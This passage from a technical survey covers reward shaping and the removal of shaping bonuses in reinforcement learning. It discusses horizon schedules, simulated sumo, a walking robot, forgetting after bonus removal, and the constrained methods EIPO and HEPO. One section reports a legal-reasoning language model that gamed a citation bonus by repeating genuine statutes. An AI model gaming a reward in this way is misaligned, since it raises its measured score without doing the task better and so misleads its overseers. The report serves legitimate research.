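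reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′) and discount factor λγ

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the guess for everything later. At λ = 1 the guess drops out and the original problem returns.

In each training round, the agent acts in the environment and stores its experience with the original rewards. The program then computes the adjusted rewards for the current λ, trains the agent on them, and raises λ for the next round. Storing only the original rewards avoids the replay-buffer problem, because old experience never carries an outdated bonus.

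A bad guess does harm until λ is high enough. Suppose the designer guesses a value of 2 for both cell 2 and cell 3 of the corridor, when the true values are 0.9 and 1. Shuttling between them is worth 1.8(1 − λ)/(1 − 0.9λ), while finishing from cell 3 is worth 1. The agent does better by shuttling until λ reaches about 0.89.

Cheng and colleagues give a similar example with ten states in a row, where the best policy accepts an early penalty for later rewards. With λ = 0.5, they tried two guesses at the states' values. The guess based on a short-sighted policy led the agent to the wrong behaviour. The guess based on a policy that moved at random led to the best behaviour, although the random policy earned less from the starting state. The random policy's values rose and fell along the row in the same pattern as the true values, which mattered more than how well the policy performed. Even the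 bad guess leads to the best policy as λ approaches 1.

They also report faster learning in simulated robot control and in procedurally generated video games. The choice of schedule may matter more than it appears to. A common measure of how far ahead an agent looks is 1/(1 − discount factor). With γ = 0.99, this is 100 steps at λ = 1 but only about 9 at λ = 0.9. If λ rises evenly from 0, the agent looks no more than about 9 steps ahead for the first nine-tenths of the schedule, and its horizon then grows elevenfold in the last tenth. Any long-term drawbacks that the guess had hidden will probably show up then.

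### Simulated wrestling

In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) used a simple time schedule to train agents for sumo and three other two-player contests. In sumo, two four-legged or humanoid bodies try to knock each other down or push each other out of a ring. The winner gets 1,000 and the loser gets −1,000, while both get −1,000 for a draw. A humanoid that moves at random will almost never win, because it first has to learn to stand.

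Early in training, the agents therefore also received a reward at every step for basics such as standing, moving forward and getting closer to a goal. Bansal and colleagues took these terms from earlier work and did not tune their weights. The reward at step t was

αₜsₜ + (1 − αₜ)R

where sₜ is the reward for basic skills and R is the result of the contest, which counts only at the last step. The weight α fell linearly to zero, typically over the first 10–15% of training.

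This formula phases the task reward in as it phases the bonus out. While α is 1, a win earns no reward, so the agent learns nothing from a lucky early win. Halfway through the schedule, a win earns 500. In ordinary shaping, the task reward has its full value from the start.

The agents spent the rest of training on the contests alone, and learned to tackle, duck, kick and fool their opponents. Many of these behaviours had no specific reward term. The agents could still stand and walk after the bonus was removed, presumably because they needed both skills to win. Bansal and colleagues also trained agents without fading out the early reward, and report that this affected the behaviour those agents learned. This comparison is evidence about how a permanent bonus distorts behaviour, but measuring retention would have required comparing the agents' basic skills just before and after the bonus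 ended.

In the penalty shoot-out, a successful defender received an extra reward of 500 for touching the ball and another 500 for still standing at the end. Bansal and colleagues added these rewards because they made the defending look more realistic, and did not fade them out. A defender can stop a goal without a realistic style, so the contest alone might not have maintained that style.

### A walking robot and a 50% threshold

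Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022), in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, removed a bonus once performance reached a threshold. They trained a four-legged robot in simulation to reach a target within six seconds and then ran the policy on a real robot. The task reward applies only in the last second, so the robot is free to choose its own route and speed. At d metres from the target, the reward is 1/(1 + d²) of its maximum.

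Because this reward is so sparse, they added a bonus for moving in the right direction. It equals the cosine of the angle between the robot's velocity and the direction to the target, which is 1 when the robot heads directly towards the target and −1 when it heads directly away. Speed doesn't affect the bonus, so moving slowly towards the target earns as much as running. If left in place, the bonus could reward a robot for taking longer to reach the target.

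The program removes the bonus once the task reward reaches 50% of its maximum, which happened within the first few of 2,000 training iterations. A robot standing one metre from its target earns half the maximum reward. Targets were between one and five metres away, so on flat ground a robot that never moved would average about 15%. The robot therefore has to make progress to reach the threshold, but it still has much to learn when the bonus is removed.

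Rudin and colleagues compared the result with those from two other reward designs. One rewarded the robot for matching a commanded velocity, and the other gave the position reward throughout the episode. The table shows the hardest version of each terrain that the robot crossed at least 95% of the time in simulation.

| Terrain | Velocity reward | Position reward throughout | Position reward at the end |
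|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, height of step | 0.22 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| Slope | 35° | 21° | 48° |
| Random steps, height | ±0.14 m | ±0.16 m | ±0.20 m |
| Obstacles, length | 0.35 m | none | 0.85 m |
| Gap, width | 0.15 m | 0.65 m | 1.20 m |
| Pit, depth | 0.10 m | 0.65 m | 0.95 m |

The design with the late reward performed best on every terrain, but the experiment tests the whole reward design, not the removal of the bonus. Rudin and colleagues say they found the bonus beneficial, but they report no run without it, with it left in place, or with a different threshold. They argue that it does not constrain the final policy because it disappears so early. This is plausible, though behaviour learned early can persist. In every run the robot learned to walk in only one direction relative to its body, such as towards its front left, which varied between runs.

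A separate penalty also helped the robot retain its walking. Throughout training, the robot received −1 whenever it moved slower than 0.1 metres per second while more than half a metre from its target. If it had stopped walking after the bonus ended, it would have started losing reward immediately.

### Retiring rewards in language-model training

*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applies performance-based removal to a language model that writes legal judgments. The task reward, which measures answer quality, always stays on. Six shaping bonuses reward features such as correct formatting, formal language and citations of real statutes, but only one is active at a time.

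Every 100 training steps, the program scores the model on held-out cases. If the best score has risen by less than 0.0005 over the last four evaluations, the program switches off the current bonus, restores the best-scoring version of the model from the period when that bonus was active, and switches on the next one. After the sixth bonus is switched off, training continues on the task reward alone.

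Hu and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, using a benchmark of 3,462 real Chinese cases. Fine-tuning on worked examples had already raised its average score from 0.6406 to 0.7667. Reinforcement learning then added a little more:

| Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Task reward only | 0.7684 |
| Task reward and all six bonuses throughout | 0.7671 |
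| Bonuses retired, model not restored | 0.7718 |
| Bonuses retired, model restored to its best version | 0.7786 |

Permanent bonuses scored slightly worse than no bonuses, and temporary ones scored slightly better. Retiring the bonuses without restoring the best version gained only 0.0034 over the task reward. This may have made no real difference, because scores differed by up to 0.0064 when Hu and colleagues varied the order of the bonuses in runs without the initial fine-tuning. Restoring the best version contributed two-thirds of the full gain of 0.0102, but it requires repeating the discarded steps, which can increase the number of training steps by up to 80%.

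A second experiment gives stronger evidence for removal. Hu and colleagues used a single bonus, the share of statute citations that are genuine, and either kept it throughout or let the program remove it. When they kept it, the citation score rose from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for applying the right law barely moved, from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to repeat citations, and the number per answer rose from 3.18 to 12.46. If two of four citations are genuine, repeating a genuine one six more times raises the share from 50% to 80% without correcting either false one.

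When the program removed the bonus, the model averaged 4.27 citations, and its score for applying the law rose to 0.681. Its citation score was 0.761, still well above where it started. Some of what the bonus taught seems to have survived, but Hu and colleagues do not give the score at the moment of removal, so the loss can't be calculated. Restoring an earlier version of the model probably also helped, since it did not have to unlearn habits picked up after that version.

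### What a temporary bonus can save

In *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, Laud and DeJong (2003) use the reward horizon to explain the benefit of shaping. The reward horizon is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it can reliably tell from the rewards whether the first decision was right. They also define a critical region, the set of states that the best policy visits, which is often a small part of the environment.

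Their learning algorithm starts in one state and tries every policy over the length of the reward horizon. Once it has enough samples to identify the best first action, it fixes that action and moves on to the states that follow. They prove that the number of episodes needed does not depend on the total number of states. The number of episodes grows slightly faster than linearly with the size of the critical region, but exponentially with the reward horizon.

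If a task takes 40 correct left-or-right choices in a row, the horizon without a bonus is 40, and the agent has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) sequences to compare. A reliable bonus after each correct choice cuts the horizon to 1, so the agent only has to compare two actions in each of 40 states, or 80 state-action pairs in total.

Laud and DeJong also tested a standard Q-learning agent on a simulated two-legged walker. They gave it a shaping bonus after every action, or the average bonus after every 5 or 15 actions. The agent took 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 episodes respectively to reach an average distance of 11 metres, compared with 7,000 without a bonus. The bonus stayed on throughout, so these figures don't show how much the agent would have retained after its removal.

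The theorem concerns the best policy for the agent's total reward, including any bonus. If the bonus changes the best policy, the agent may learn the wrong one sooner. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano, 2022) builds shaped rewards into a novelty-based exploration method. The paper proves that particular choices of shaping reduce the number of samples needed, and in its experiments the shaping did not reduce final performance.

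When the designer removes the bonus from the 40-choice task, the reward horizon goes back to 40. An agent that already reaches the goal doesn't have to repeat the search. But if further training damages its policy enough that it stops reaching the goal, it has to find the goal again among a trillion sequences, without the bonus.

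## How learned behaviour is lost when a bonus ends

Researchers usually test removal in small tasks, which are weak tests of Ranking and Retention because an agent that loses its way to the goal can soon find it again. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), from the group that developed PBIM, ran a harder test in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. They faded out an exploration bonus in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which agents rarely score without one.

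### Montezuma's Revenge after the bonus

The player crosses a series of rooms full of traps and enemies, and scores points for collecting keys and treasure. Because the points are far apart, Forbes and colleagues added a bonus from random network distillation (RND), which is large when the screen is unlike those a neural network has been trained on. The bonus also tends to make agents seek out danger, a habit known as "dancing with skulls", which is a reason to remove it.

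Twenty agents trained with the bonus at full weight throughout. For another 20, the weight fell linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 15,000 training iterations, half of the run. In the second half, these agents had only the game's own points to learn from. All 40 agents used PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from recent experience.

The group with the fading bonus did well at first. Its average score dropped rapidly as the bonus weight approached zero, and it never recovered, even though half of the training remained.

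| Method | Runs | Result against a constant bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus faded to zero by halfway | 20 | lower, p = 0.059 |
| GRM, with the average bonus subtracted | 10 | lower, p = 0.009 |
| GRM, without this | 10 | lower, p = 0.031 |
| PBIM, both versions | 1 each | never scored |

The evidence that fading the bonus is worse than keeping it constant is suggestive at best. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cut-off. There is stronger evidence that the agents lost some of what they had learned, because their average performance over 20 runs rose and then fell. The faded group also finished well below three versions of ADOPS, a method that keeps giving an adjusted bonus (p < 0.0001 for each).

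PBIM failed because its final penalty grows with the length of the episode. Episodes could last 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99, so the final penalties were on the order of 10¹⁹. The agents soon chose to stand still with a probability of almost 1. With GRM, shorter delays before repayment worked better, and a delay of one step, the setting closest to having no bonus, worked best. In theory, PBIM and GRM both leave the best policy unchanged, but here they mainly hindered Discovery.

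The faded bonus failed differently, because Ranking held but Retention did not. All the rewards in this game are positive, and Forbes and colleagues trained on the actual points, divided by 1,000, instead of clipping large rewards as earlier work had done. An agent that kept reaching the points it had already found would therefore have scored more than the agents did after the drop.

### A better weight and a different method

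Forbes and colleagues suspect that the early gains came from the weight passing through better values on its way to zero, rather than from fading as such. They think the starting weight of 1 was too high. It was a default from the original RND work, which had not tried other values. A version of ADOPS that started at half the weight also learned faster, which supports this explanation. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) reports that the weight of an exploration bonus can have a large effect, with a 3.3-fold increase destroying performance in its experiments.

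The early rise therefore doesn't justify removing the bonus. A constant bonus with a lower weight might have reached the same early scores and kept them. If so, removing the bonus did more harm than the comparison with a weight of 1 suggests.

The experiment also differs from the method it was meant to test. Forbes and colleagues call the faded bonus PIES, but they reduced the bonus in the reward itself. The original version by Behboudian and colleagues fades a bias on the choice of action and leaves the agent with separate estimates for the task. A PPO agent has no such estimates, because it chooses its actions with a policy network that the bonus has helped to train.

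The failure is therefore evidence against fading an exploration bonus in the reward, but weaker evidence about the original PIES. PIES might not have done any better, though, because it too would have stopped steering the agent towards unfamiliar rooms halfway through training.

Forbes and colleagues did not isolate the cause of the fall. Several mechanisms could produce one, and they can reinforce each other.

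### Too few successes to learn from

Once the bonus is gone, the algorithm can improve the policy only where task returns differ. Suppose that success earns 1 and failure 0, and that the agent makes n attempts between updates, each with a probability p of success. The chance that none of them succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 32 attempts, this gives:

| Success rate | Average successes in 32 attempts | Chance of no success |
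|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.16 | 85% |
| 2% | 0.64 | 52% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 19% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.4% |
| 30% | 9.6 | 0.001% |

At a success rate of 2%, more than half of the batches contain no success. At 30%, this happens about once in 90,000 updates. While the bonus was on, the attempts in a batch with no success still had different returns, so the agent could learn from them. Larger batches help, but at 2% a batch needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

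A batch with no successes leaves the policy unchanged if all the returns are zero and the algorithm compares them only with each other. The policy can still drift for other reasons, such as errors in the value estimates or, in a network that learns several tasks, updates from the other tasks. At a 30% success rate, successes correct this drift at nearly every update, but at 2% the policy may drift through several updates in a row, which can lower the success rate and make another batch without successes more likely.

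Penalties for failure make an agent with a low success rate more likely to lose a learned behaviour, because doing nothing can earn more than trying. Suppose that a success earns 1, a failed attempt loses 0.05 and doing nothing earns 0. At a success rate of 30%, an attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.265 on average. At 2%, it earns 0.02 − 0.98 × 0.05 = −0.029, so the agent does better by doing nothing. The break-even rate is just under 5%.

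This exposes a weakness in the Ranking premise as stated earlier. The task reward ranks the trajectories correctly, because any successful trajectory scores higher than doing nothing. But the algorithm responds to average results, and an agent with a 2% success rate scores lower on average when it tries than when it does nothing.

In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, agents trained without a bonus stopped trying to reach the goal in the same way. They learned to avoid falls entirely, let each episode run to its limit of 128 steps, and never reached the goal in 20 million steps of training. Agents with a bonus fell more often, and some reached the goal. The first group never had a bonus, but an agent whose bonus ends while its success rate is below break-even has the same incentive to avoid falls.

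### Value estimates that still include the bonus

The corridor agent with b = 0.5 kept shuttling after the bonus ended because its stored estimates still included the bonus. Algorithms such as PPO have a related problem. They subtract a predicted value from the return of each attempt, and the difference, called the advantage, determines whether the actions in that attempt become more or less likely.

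Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of episodes and also collects bonuses worth 1 in every episode. Its predicted value at the start is 1.3. Just after the bonuses are abruptly removed, a success returns 1 and a failure returns 0, so the advantages are −0.3 and −1.3. The update then lowers the probability of every action the agent took, including the ones that led to success.

This error is the same for every action in a state, so it makes individual updates noisier but does not change the average update. A more serious error arises when the algorithm uses the predicted value of a later state in place of the rest of the return, as PPO usually does. The algorithm then overestimates actions that lead towards states where the bonus used to be high, and averaging over more episodes does not correct this. The error lasts until the value network has learned the new reward.

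Bahrpeyma points out that learning only from fresh experience avoids the outdated rewards in a replay buffer but not this lag. Keeping an exact record of past bonuses does not remove it either, because the network still has to follow a moving target. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study comparing ways of storing and recomputing old rewards.

Fading the bonus out slowly keeps the value estimates from lagging far behind the change in reward. Forbes and colleagues did this, and they also followed the common practice of estimating the value of the game's points separately from the value of the bonus. Outdated estimates are therefore unlikely to be the main reason performance fell in Montezuma's Revenge.

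### Exploration that stops too early

The agent may not have seen every part of the task when the bonus ends. Each new room in Montezuma's Revenge requires a new search, so an agent that reliably reaches the third room may never learn to score in the fourth. This alone would keep the score flat. But an agent that has become less likely to try unfamiliar actions is also less likely to recover a behaviour it has lost, which can contribute to a fall in the score.

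Novelty bonuses can fade even when no schedule reduces them. *Interesting Object, Curious Agent* (2021) reports that several, including RND, shrank quickly, and gives this as a reason that agents relying on them performed poorly. The paper's method resets its counts of what the agent has seen so that its bonus does not fade.

Something similar can happen with an entropy bonus, which encourages the agent to keep its choice of actions random. In *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020), agents climbed a tower whose higher floors introduced new puzzles, while the weight of the entropy bonus fell linearly to zero during training. Some agents got stuck at the corner of an exit door and pushed forward endlessly. The paper's tentative explanation is that the policy had become too deterministic to try anything else. The learning rate also fell to zero, so by the end of training the agents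 could not have learned from escaping by chance.

A designer can stop rewarding progress towards a known goal once the agent reaches that goal reliably. It is much harder to tell when an exploration bonus is no longer needed, because this depends on what the agent has not yet found.

### Updates elsewhere that overwrite a skill

Because a neural network uses the same weights for every state, training on one part of a task can damage what it has learned about another.

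In *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) showed that new learning can damage earlier learning within a single game. Their agent, which had an exploration bonus, levelled off at 6,600 points in Montezuma's Revenge. A second agent with separate weights started where the first had got stuck and reached a maximum of 14,500. Neither longer training nor a larger network got the original agent past 6,600. The original agent's stored experience already included states beyond that point, so the researchers concluded that it could not learn about the later states without damaging its play in the earlier ones.

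Researchers trained the network on one segment of a game at a time and measured its prediction errors on the others. In Montezuma's Revenge, training on any of the first five segments increased the errors on all the others, whereas in Pong it generally reduced them. Starting a separate agent at the point where the first stopped improving raised the score in 75% of Atari games, so this interference between segments is common.

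An agent can also lose a skill because it stops visiting the states that require that skill. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, divide the states of a task into those close to the start and those far from it. If the agent gets slightly worse in the close states, it seldom reaches the far ones. Training then concentrates on the close states, and its skill in the far ones decays. They list slight changes in the reward among the common triggers of this loss, and removing a bonus changes the reward.

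In one experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull a peg out of a wall and push another object around a wall. It had already learned the last two stages, but it lost them when it was trained on the whole sequence in the ordinary way, and it ended up no better than an arm trained from scratch. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the earlier policy in states stored from those two stages, the arm completed all four stages 80% of the time.

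Similar losses occurred in NetHack, a game set in a dungeon with many levels. An agent that scored about 5,000 points got worse with ordinary further training, but training with a related penalty raised its score to more than 10,000. Without the penalty, the agent lost skills such as solving a level of box-pushing puzzles. That level gives no immediate reward, so the agent turned to actions that brought reward sooner, even though skipping the level is worse in the long run. A subgoal is in a similar position once its bonus ends, because only a distant reward still reinforces it.

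This mechanism could explain the fall that Forbes and colleagues observed. If their agents became a little less reliable in the early rooms as the bonus shrank, they would have reached the later rooms less often and gradually forgotten how to score there. Testing this would require starting the agents in the later rooms before and after removing the bonus.

### How much language models forget

Researchers can measure forgetting in more detail in language models, because they can retest a model on hundreds of separate tasks. Two studies from late 2026 did this, but neither removed a shaping bonus, so their results describe forgetting that occurs while the task reward stays the same. Training after a bonus is removed could also cause this kind of forgetting, on top of any damage from the removal itself.

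In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of the open model Qwen3.5, with four billion and nine billion parameters, to fix software bugs. When a model solved a task in all eight attempts of a group, the program permanently removed that task from training. By step 350, it had removed 44% of the 7,500 tasks for the smaller model and 41% for the larger.

Liu and colleagues then sampled 300 retired tasks from each of three sources and gave the models from steps 350 and 500 four attempts at each task.

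| Source of retired tasks | 4 billion, step 350 | 4 billion, step 500 | 9 billion, step 350 | 9 billion, step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 0.952 | 0.851 | 0.973 | 0.968 |
| SWE-rebench | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.963 | 0.951 |
| Scale-SWE | 0.968 | 0.852 | 0.970 | 0.967 |

The smaller model had mastered these tasks by step 350, but 150 steps later its score on them was about 0.1 lower. The larger model's score barely changed. Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to retain a growing set of solved tasks while learning the harder ones. The evidence is a single comparison between two models, so the model size at which forgetting stops mattering could be quite different in other settings.

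Part of the loss came from malformed and cut-off attempts, which score −1. On the R2E-Gym tasks, these rose from 3 to 28 out of 1,200. Even if all 25 additional attempts would otherwise have scored 1, they would explain only about 0.04 of the 0.10 drop.

The training score hid most of the damage because it included full marks for every retired task. Between steps 250 and 450, the training score fell by 3.4%, while the smaller model's success rate on a separate benchmark fell by 13.4%. A designer who removes a bonus could similarly miss a loss if the score they watch doesn't test the skill the bonus supported.

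In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) asked why models forget even when the set of training questions never changes. The algorithm they studied has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. It has no value network that could become outdated. However, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong produces no update, so the questions that contribute to training change as the model changes.

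To isolate the effect of this shifting sequence, Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning and trained two fresh copies of the original model to imitate them. One copy received the answers in their original order and the other in random order. They define forgetting as the gap between a model's best success rate so far on each question and its current rate, averaged over all questions. The copy trained in the original order forgot more in all six combinations of model and subject. For Llama 3.2 3B on programming questions, the gap was 12.4 percentage points with the original order and 4.3 with random order.

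The loss of practice on mastered questions, which stop producing updates, can't fully explain the forgetting. Similar forgetting occurred when Shen and colleagues put the groups with only correct answers back into the data.

They then tried replay during reinforcement learning. The program stored successful answers and, at every step, also trained the model to reproduce a sample of them, with a tenth of the weight of the main objective. This reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. For an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics, forgetting fell from 17.5 points to 4.5, and the final success rate rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. Replay also slightly reduced the model's gains before subtracting forgetting, which were 22.1 points compared with 28.2 without replay.

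The exception was a set of cryptarithms, puzzles in which letters stand for digits. Ordinary training had the smaller gap there, but only because it largely stopped improving within 150 steps. Its final success rate was 31.8%, the same as the share of puzzles it could solve at least once in 64 tries. The model was therefore solving almost every puzzle either every time or never, which left hardly any mixed groups to learn from. With replay, it reached 58.6%.

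Once the model stopped producing correct answers to a puzzle, it got no learning signal from the reward for that puzzle, even though the reward had not changed. An agent that stops succeeding after a bonus ends would have the same problem.

### What makes retention likely

Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026), in *Learning Under Forgetting*, offer a simple model of what survives in a network. At every step, a learned pattern loses a fraction d of its strength. Whenever the pattern comes up in training, it first regains a fraction η of what is missing. If it comes up in a share p of the steps, its average strength settles at

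(1 − d)ηp / (d + (1 − d)ηp)

of the maximum. With d = 0.001 and η = 0.01, a skill that the agent practises in 30% of steps keeps about 75% of its strength, and one that it practises in 2% of steps keeps about 17%.

The model does not cover reinforcement learning, where an agent that succeeds less often has fewer successes to reinforce, so a decline can cause further decline. The best single predictor of retention is therefore probably how often the agent earns the task reward just before the bonus ends. With 32 attempts per update, a success rate of 30% is comfortably high, but 2% is risky. If failed attempts carry a penalty, the rate also has to be well above break-even.

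How regularly the task requires the behaviour also matters. The sumo wrestlers trained by Bansal and colleagues have to stay on their feet in every contest, and the robot trained by Rudin and colleagues usually has to walk to reach its target, so both keep practising after the bonus ends. A skill needed only in the tenth room of a game gets much less practice. An agent that survives each of the first nine rooms 90% of the time reaches the tenth in 39% of episodes. If its survival rate per room falls to 80%, it reaches the tenth room in 13%.

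An agent that has already found every important part of the task can do without an exploration bonus. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents still had rooms to discover, and reaching the rooms they knew depended on a long chain of earlier successes. The sumo wrestlers and the robot had less left to discover and relied less on such chains.

The learning algorithm can reduce the remaining risk. Estimating the task reward and the bonus separately avoids much of the disruption when the bonus is removed, and fading the bonus out slowly gives the rest of the network time to adjust. Smaller updates also help. In one of the mathematics experiments by Shen and colleagues, ordinary training collapsed at the two highest learning rates tried, while training with replay remained stable.

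## Letting performance on the task limit the bonus

A schedule removes the bonus at a fixed point in training, regardless of how well the agent performs. A performance threshold is more flexible, but it acts only once, so the bonus stays off if the score later falls. Other methods compare the agent's task return with a reference throughout training and adjust the weight of the bonus accordingly.

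### Two policies side by side

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, developed extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO) for exploration bonuses. It trains two policies. The mixed policy maximises the task reward plus the bonus, and the task-only policy maximises the task reward. If J(π) is the task return of a policy π and B(π) is its return from bonuses, the goal is to

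maximise J(π) + B(π), subject to J(π) being as high as any policy can achieve

Nobody knows the highest achievable task return in advance, so EIPO instead requires the mixed policy to earn at least as much task return as the task-only policy, which ignores the bonus.

A task-only policy that searched alone might never find a reward, and it would then set a standard of zero for the mixed policy. In EIPO, the two policies therefore take turns acting and learn from each other's trajectories, so the task-only policy can learn from rewards that the mixed policy finds. Training thus produces a task-only policy that never received the bonus but learned partly from trajectories the bonus helped to find.

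### Turning the constraint into a weight

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, adapted the idea to hand-written bonuses, which they call heuristic rewards. Their method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation (HEPO), uses a different reference, a policy π_B trained on the bonus alone:

maximise J(π) + B(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_B)

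The usual way to handle such a constraint is to add it to the objective with a multiplier μ, which can be zero or positive. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L(π, μ) = J(π) + B(π) + μ[J(π) − J(π_B)]

The program maximizes L over the policy and minimizes it over μ. If the policy breaks the constraint, the bracket is negative, so increasing μ lowers L. Only improving the policy's task return can remove this growing penalty. If the policy outperforms the reference, the bracket is positive, and L is smallest when μ is zero.

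The policy π has no control over J(π_B), so that term drops out when the program updates π. What remains is

(1 + μ)J(π) + B(π)

This is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of (1 + μ)r + F at each step, where r is the task reward and F the bonus. The slope of L with respect to μ is J(π) − J(π_B), so gradient descent with a step size of 0.01 gives

new μ = μ − 0.01 × [J(π) − J(π_B)]

with a floor at zero. Suppose that μ is 0.5, a success is worth 1, and the policy succeeds in 30% of episodes while the bonus-only policy succeeds in 50%. The gap is −0.2, so μ rises to 0.502 and the weight on the task reward rises from 1.5 to 1.502. With the success rates reversed, μ would fall to 0.498.

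Steps of 0.002 change μ slowly. Lee and colleagues get larger steps by passing the median of the last eight estimates of the gap to Adam, an optimiser that rescales gradients. When the gap is steady, each step is about 0.01, however small the gap is. They start μ at zero. In each round of training, the two policies collect half of the trajectories each, and both learn from all of them.

### What each reference does in the corridor

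EIPO changes the weight of the task reward in the same way, but its reference is the task-only policy. In the corridor with a bonus of 0.5 for each step right, suppose the task-only policy has learned to walk to cell 4, for a return of 0.729. A mixed policy that shuttles has a task return of 0, so EIPO raises the task reward's weight, 1 + μ. Finishing from cell 3 is worth (1 + μ) + 0.5 and shuttling is worth 2.37, so finishing becomes the better choice once μ passes 0.87. The bonus relative to the task reward is then 0.5/1.87, or about 0.27. EIPO therefore reaches the threshold for a harmless bonus calculated at the start, without needing that calculation.

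HEPO would not help here. The bonus-only policy shuttles and never reaches the goal, so J(π_B) is 0. A policy that also shuttles satisfies the constraint, so μ stays at zero and nothing pushes the agent towards cell 4. HEPO's constraint helps only when the bonus alone leads to decent performance on the task.

### Why the bonus may never reach zero

Both methods leave the bonus at full size and scale up the task reward. The bonus's weight relative to the task reward is 1/(1 + μ), which is a tenth when μ is 9 and never reaches zero. In the corridor, μ stops rising as soon as the agent matches its reference, when the bonus's relative weight is still more than half its original value.

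If the agent beats its reference, the multiplier μ falls and the bonus regains influence. This is intentional, because an agent that does better with the bonus than the reference does without it may still gain from exploring. Chen and colleagues demonstrated the adjustment on a small map with a goal at the top and a corridor of distracting objects at the bottom. The objects moved at the start of every episode, so they stayed novel. The multiplier fell until the agent began to find the goal, which took between 500,000 and a million frames, and later rose as the agent concentrated on it.

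In most of the Atari games tested, μ also rose during training. In Carnival, a shooting gallery game, μ fell, and the score jumped near the end of training, when a fixed schedule would have been withdrawing the bonus.

The remaining bonus sometimes does harm. When Chen and colleagues tried a different exploration bonus, based on errors in predicting the next state, EIPO did poorly in the racing game Enduro, which they attribute to its inability to turn the bonus off completely. *CIM* (2022) similarly criticises exploration bonuses that never shrink to zero, because they bias the final policy. Its method maximises exploration subject to a target for the task return. The target starts at zero, so the agent is free to explore, and rises as the agent's performance improves.

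None of this tests Retention, because the bonus is still there at the end. Switching it off after training with EIPO or HEPO and then continuing to train would carry the usual risks. The change in reward would be small if μ had already reached 9, but as large as ever if μ had returned to zero.

### Results on simulated robots

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a robot simulator, and 20 tasks in which two robot hands manipulate objects. They ran each method five times per task. The task reward was usually the distance travelled or a 1 for reaching the goal. The benchmarks' designers had already written detailed bonuses, for example rewarding a four-legged walker for staying upright, facing the right way and not wasting energy.

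| What the agent maximised | Task performance |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | worse than the bonus alone |
| Task reward plus a potential-based version of the bonus | no better than task reward only |
| Horizon method of Cheng and colleagues | better than task reward only, but not better than the bonus alone |
| EIPO | better than task reward only, but not better than the bonus alone |
| Task reward plus the bonus, equal weights | slightly worse than the bonus alone |
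| HEPO | better than the bonus alone |

A randomly chosen HEPO run beat a randomly chosen bonus-only run on the same task 62% of the time, with a confidence interval above 50%. If HEPO always did at least as well as a policy trained on the bonus, it would not have lost the other 38%, so the constraint holds only loosely in practice. However, some losses are due to chance differences between runs, and HEPO's internal reference is not the same policy as the separately trained one. HEPO's advantage was larger with bonuses written by non-experts.

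When Lee and colleagues replaced the bonus-only reference with a task-only one in three of the tasks, performance dropped, sometimes below that of the bonus alone. Task-only policies learn little in these tasks, so they set a low standard. In the corridor, the bonus-only policy sets the low standard instead. A designer should therefore choose whichever reference is likely to do better on the task, though this may be hard to know before training.

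### Results on Atari

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, using the novelty bonus from random network distillation. Simply adding this bonus to the task reward was no better on average than using the task reward alone, beating it in 49% of comparisons. EIPO beat the task reward alone in 65% of comparisons and a linearly fading bonus in 59%.

The table gives average scores in six of the games. The three methods with a bonus all rescale the game's points in the same way.

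| Game | Task reward only | Constant bonus | Fading bonus | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Bond | 13,416 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Enduro | 1,025 | 815 | 1,096 | 1,093 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| Frostbite | 1,011 | 1,731 | 3,368 | 5,290 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |

Rescaling the points accounts for some of the improvement over earlier work. In James Bond, the original version of the bonus scored 3,972, and rescaling alone raised that to 13,474. But a method that kept a mixed policy close to a task-only policy without imposing the constraint did no better than the constant bonus, which suggests that the constraint itself contributes to EIPO's advantage.

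The fading bonus also did well, outperforming the original constant bonus across the games as a whole. Even in Montezuma's Revenge, it finished only slightly below the constant bonus, unlike the faded agents that Forbes and colleagues later trained. EIPO was better on average, but the fading bonus, which follows a simple schedule, beat it clearly in Gopher and Venture and narrowly in Enduro.

### The best score so far as the reference

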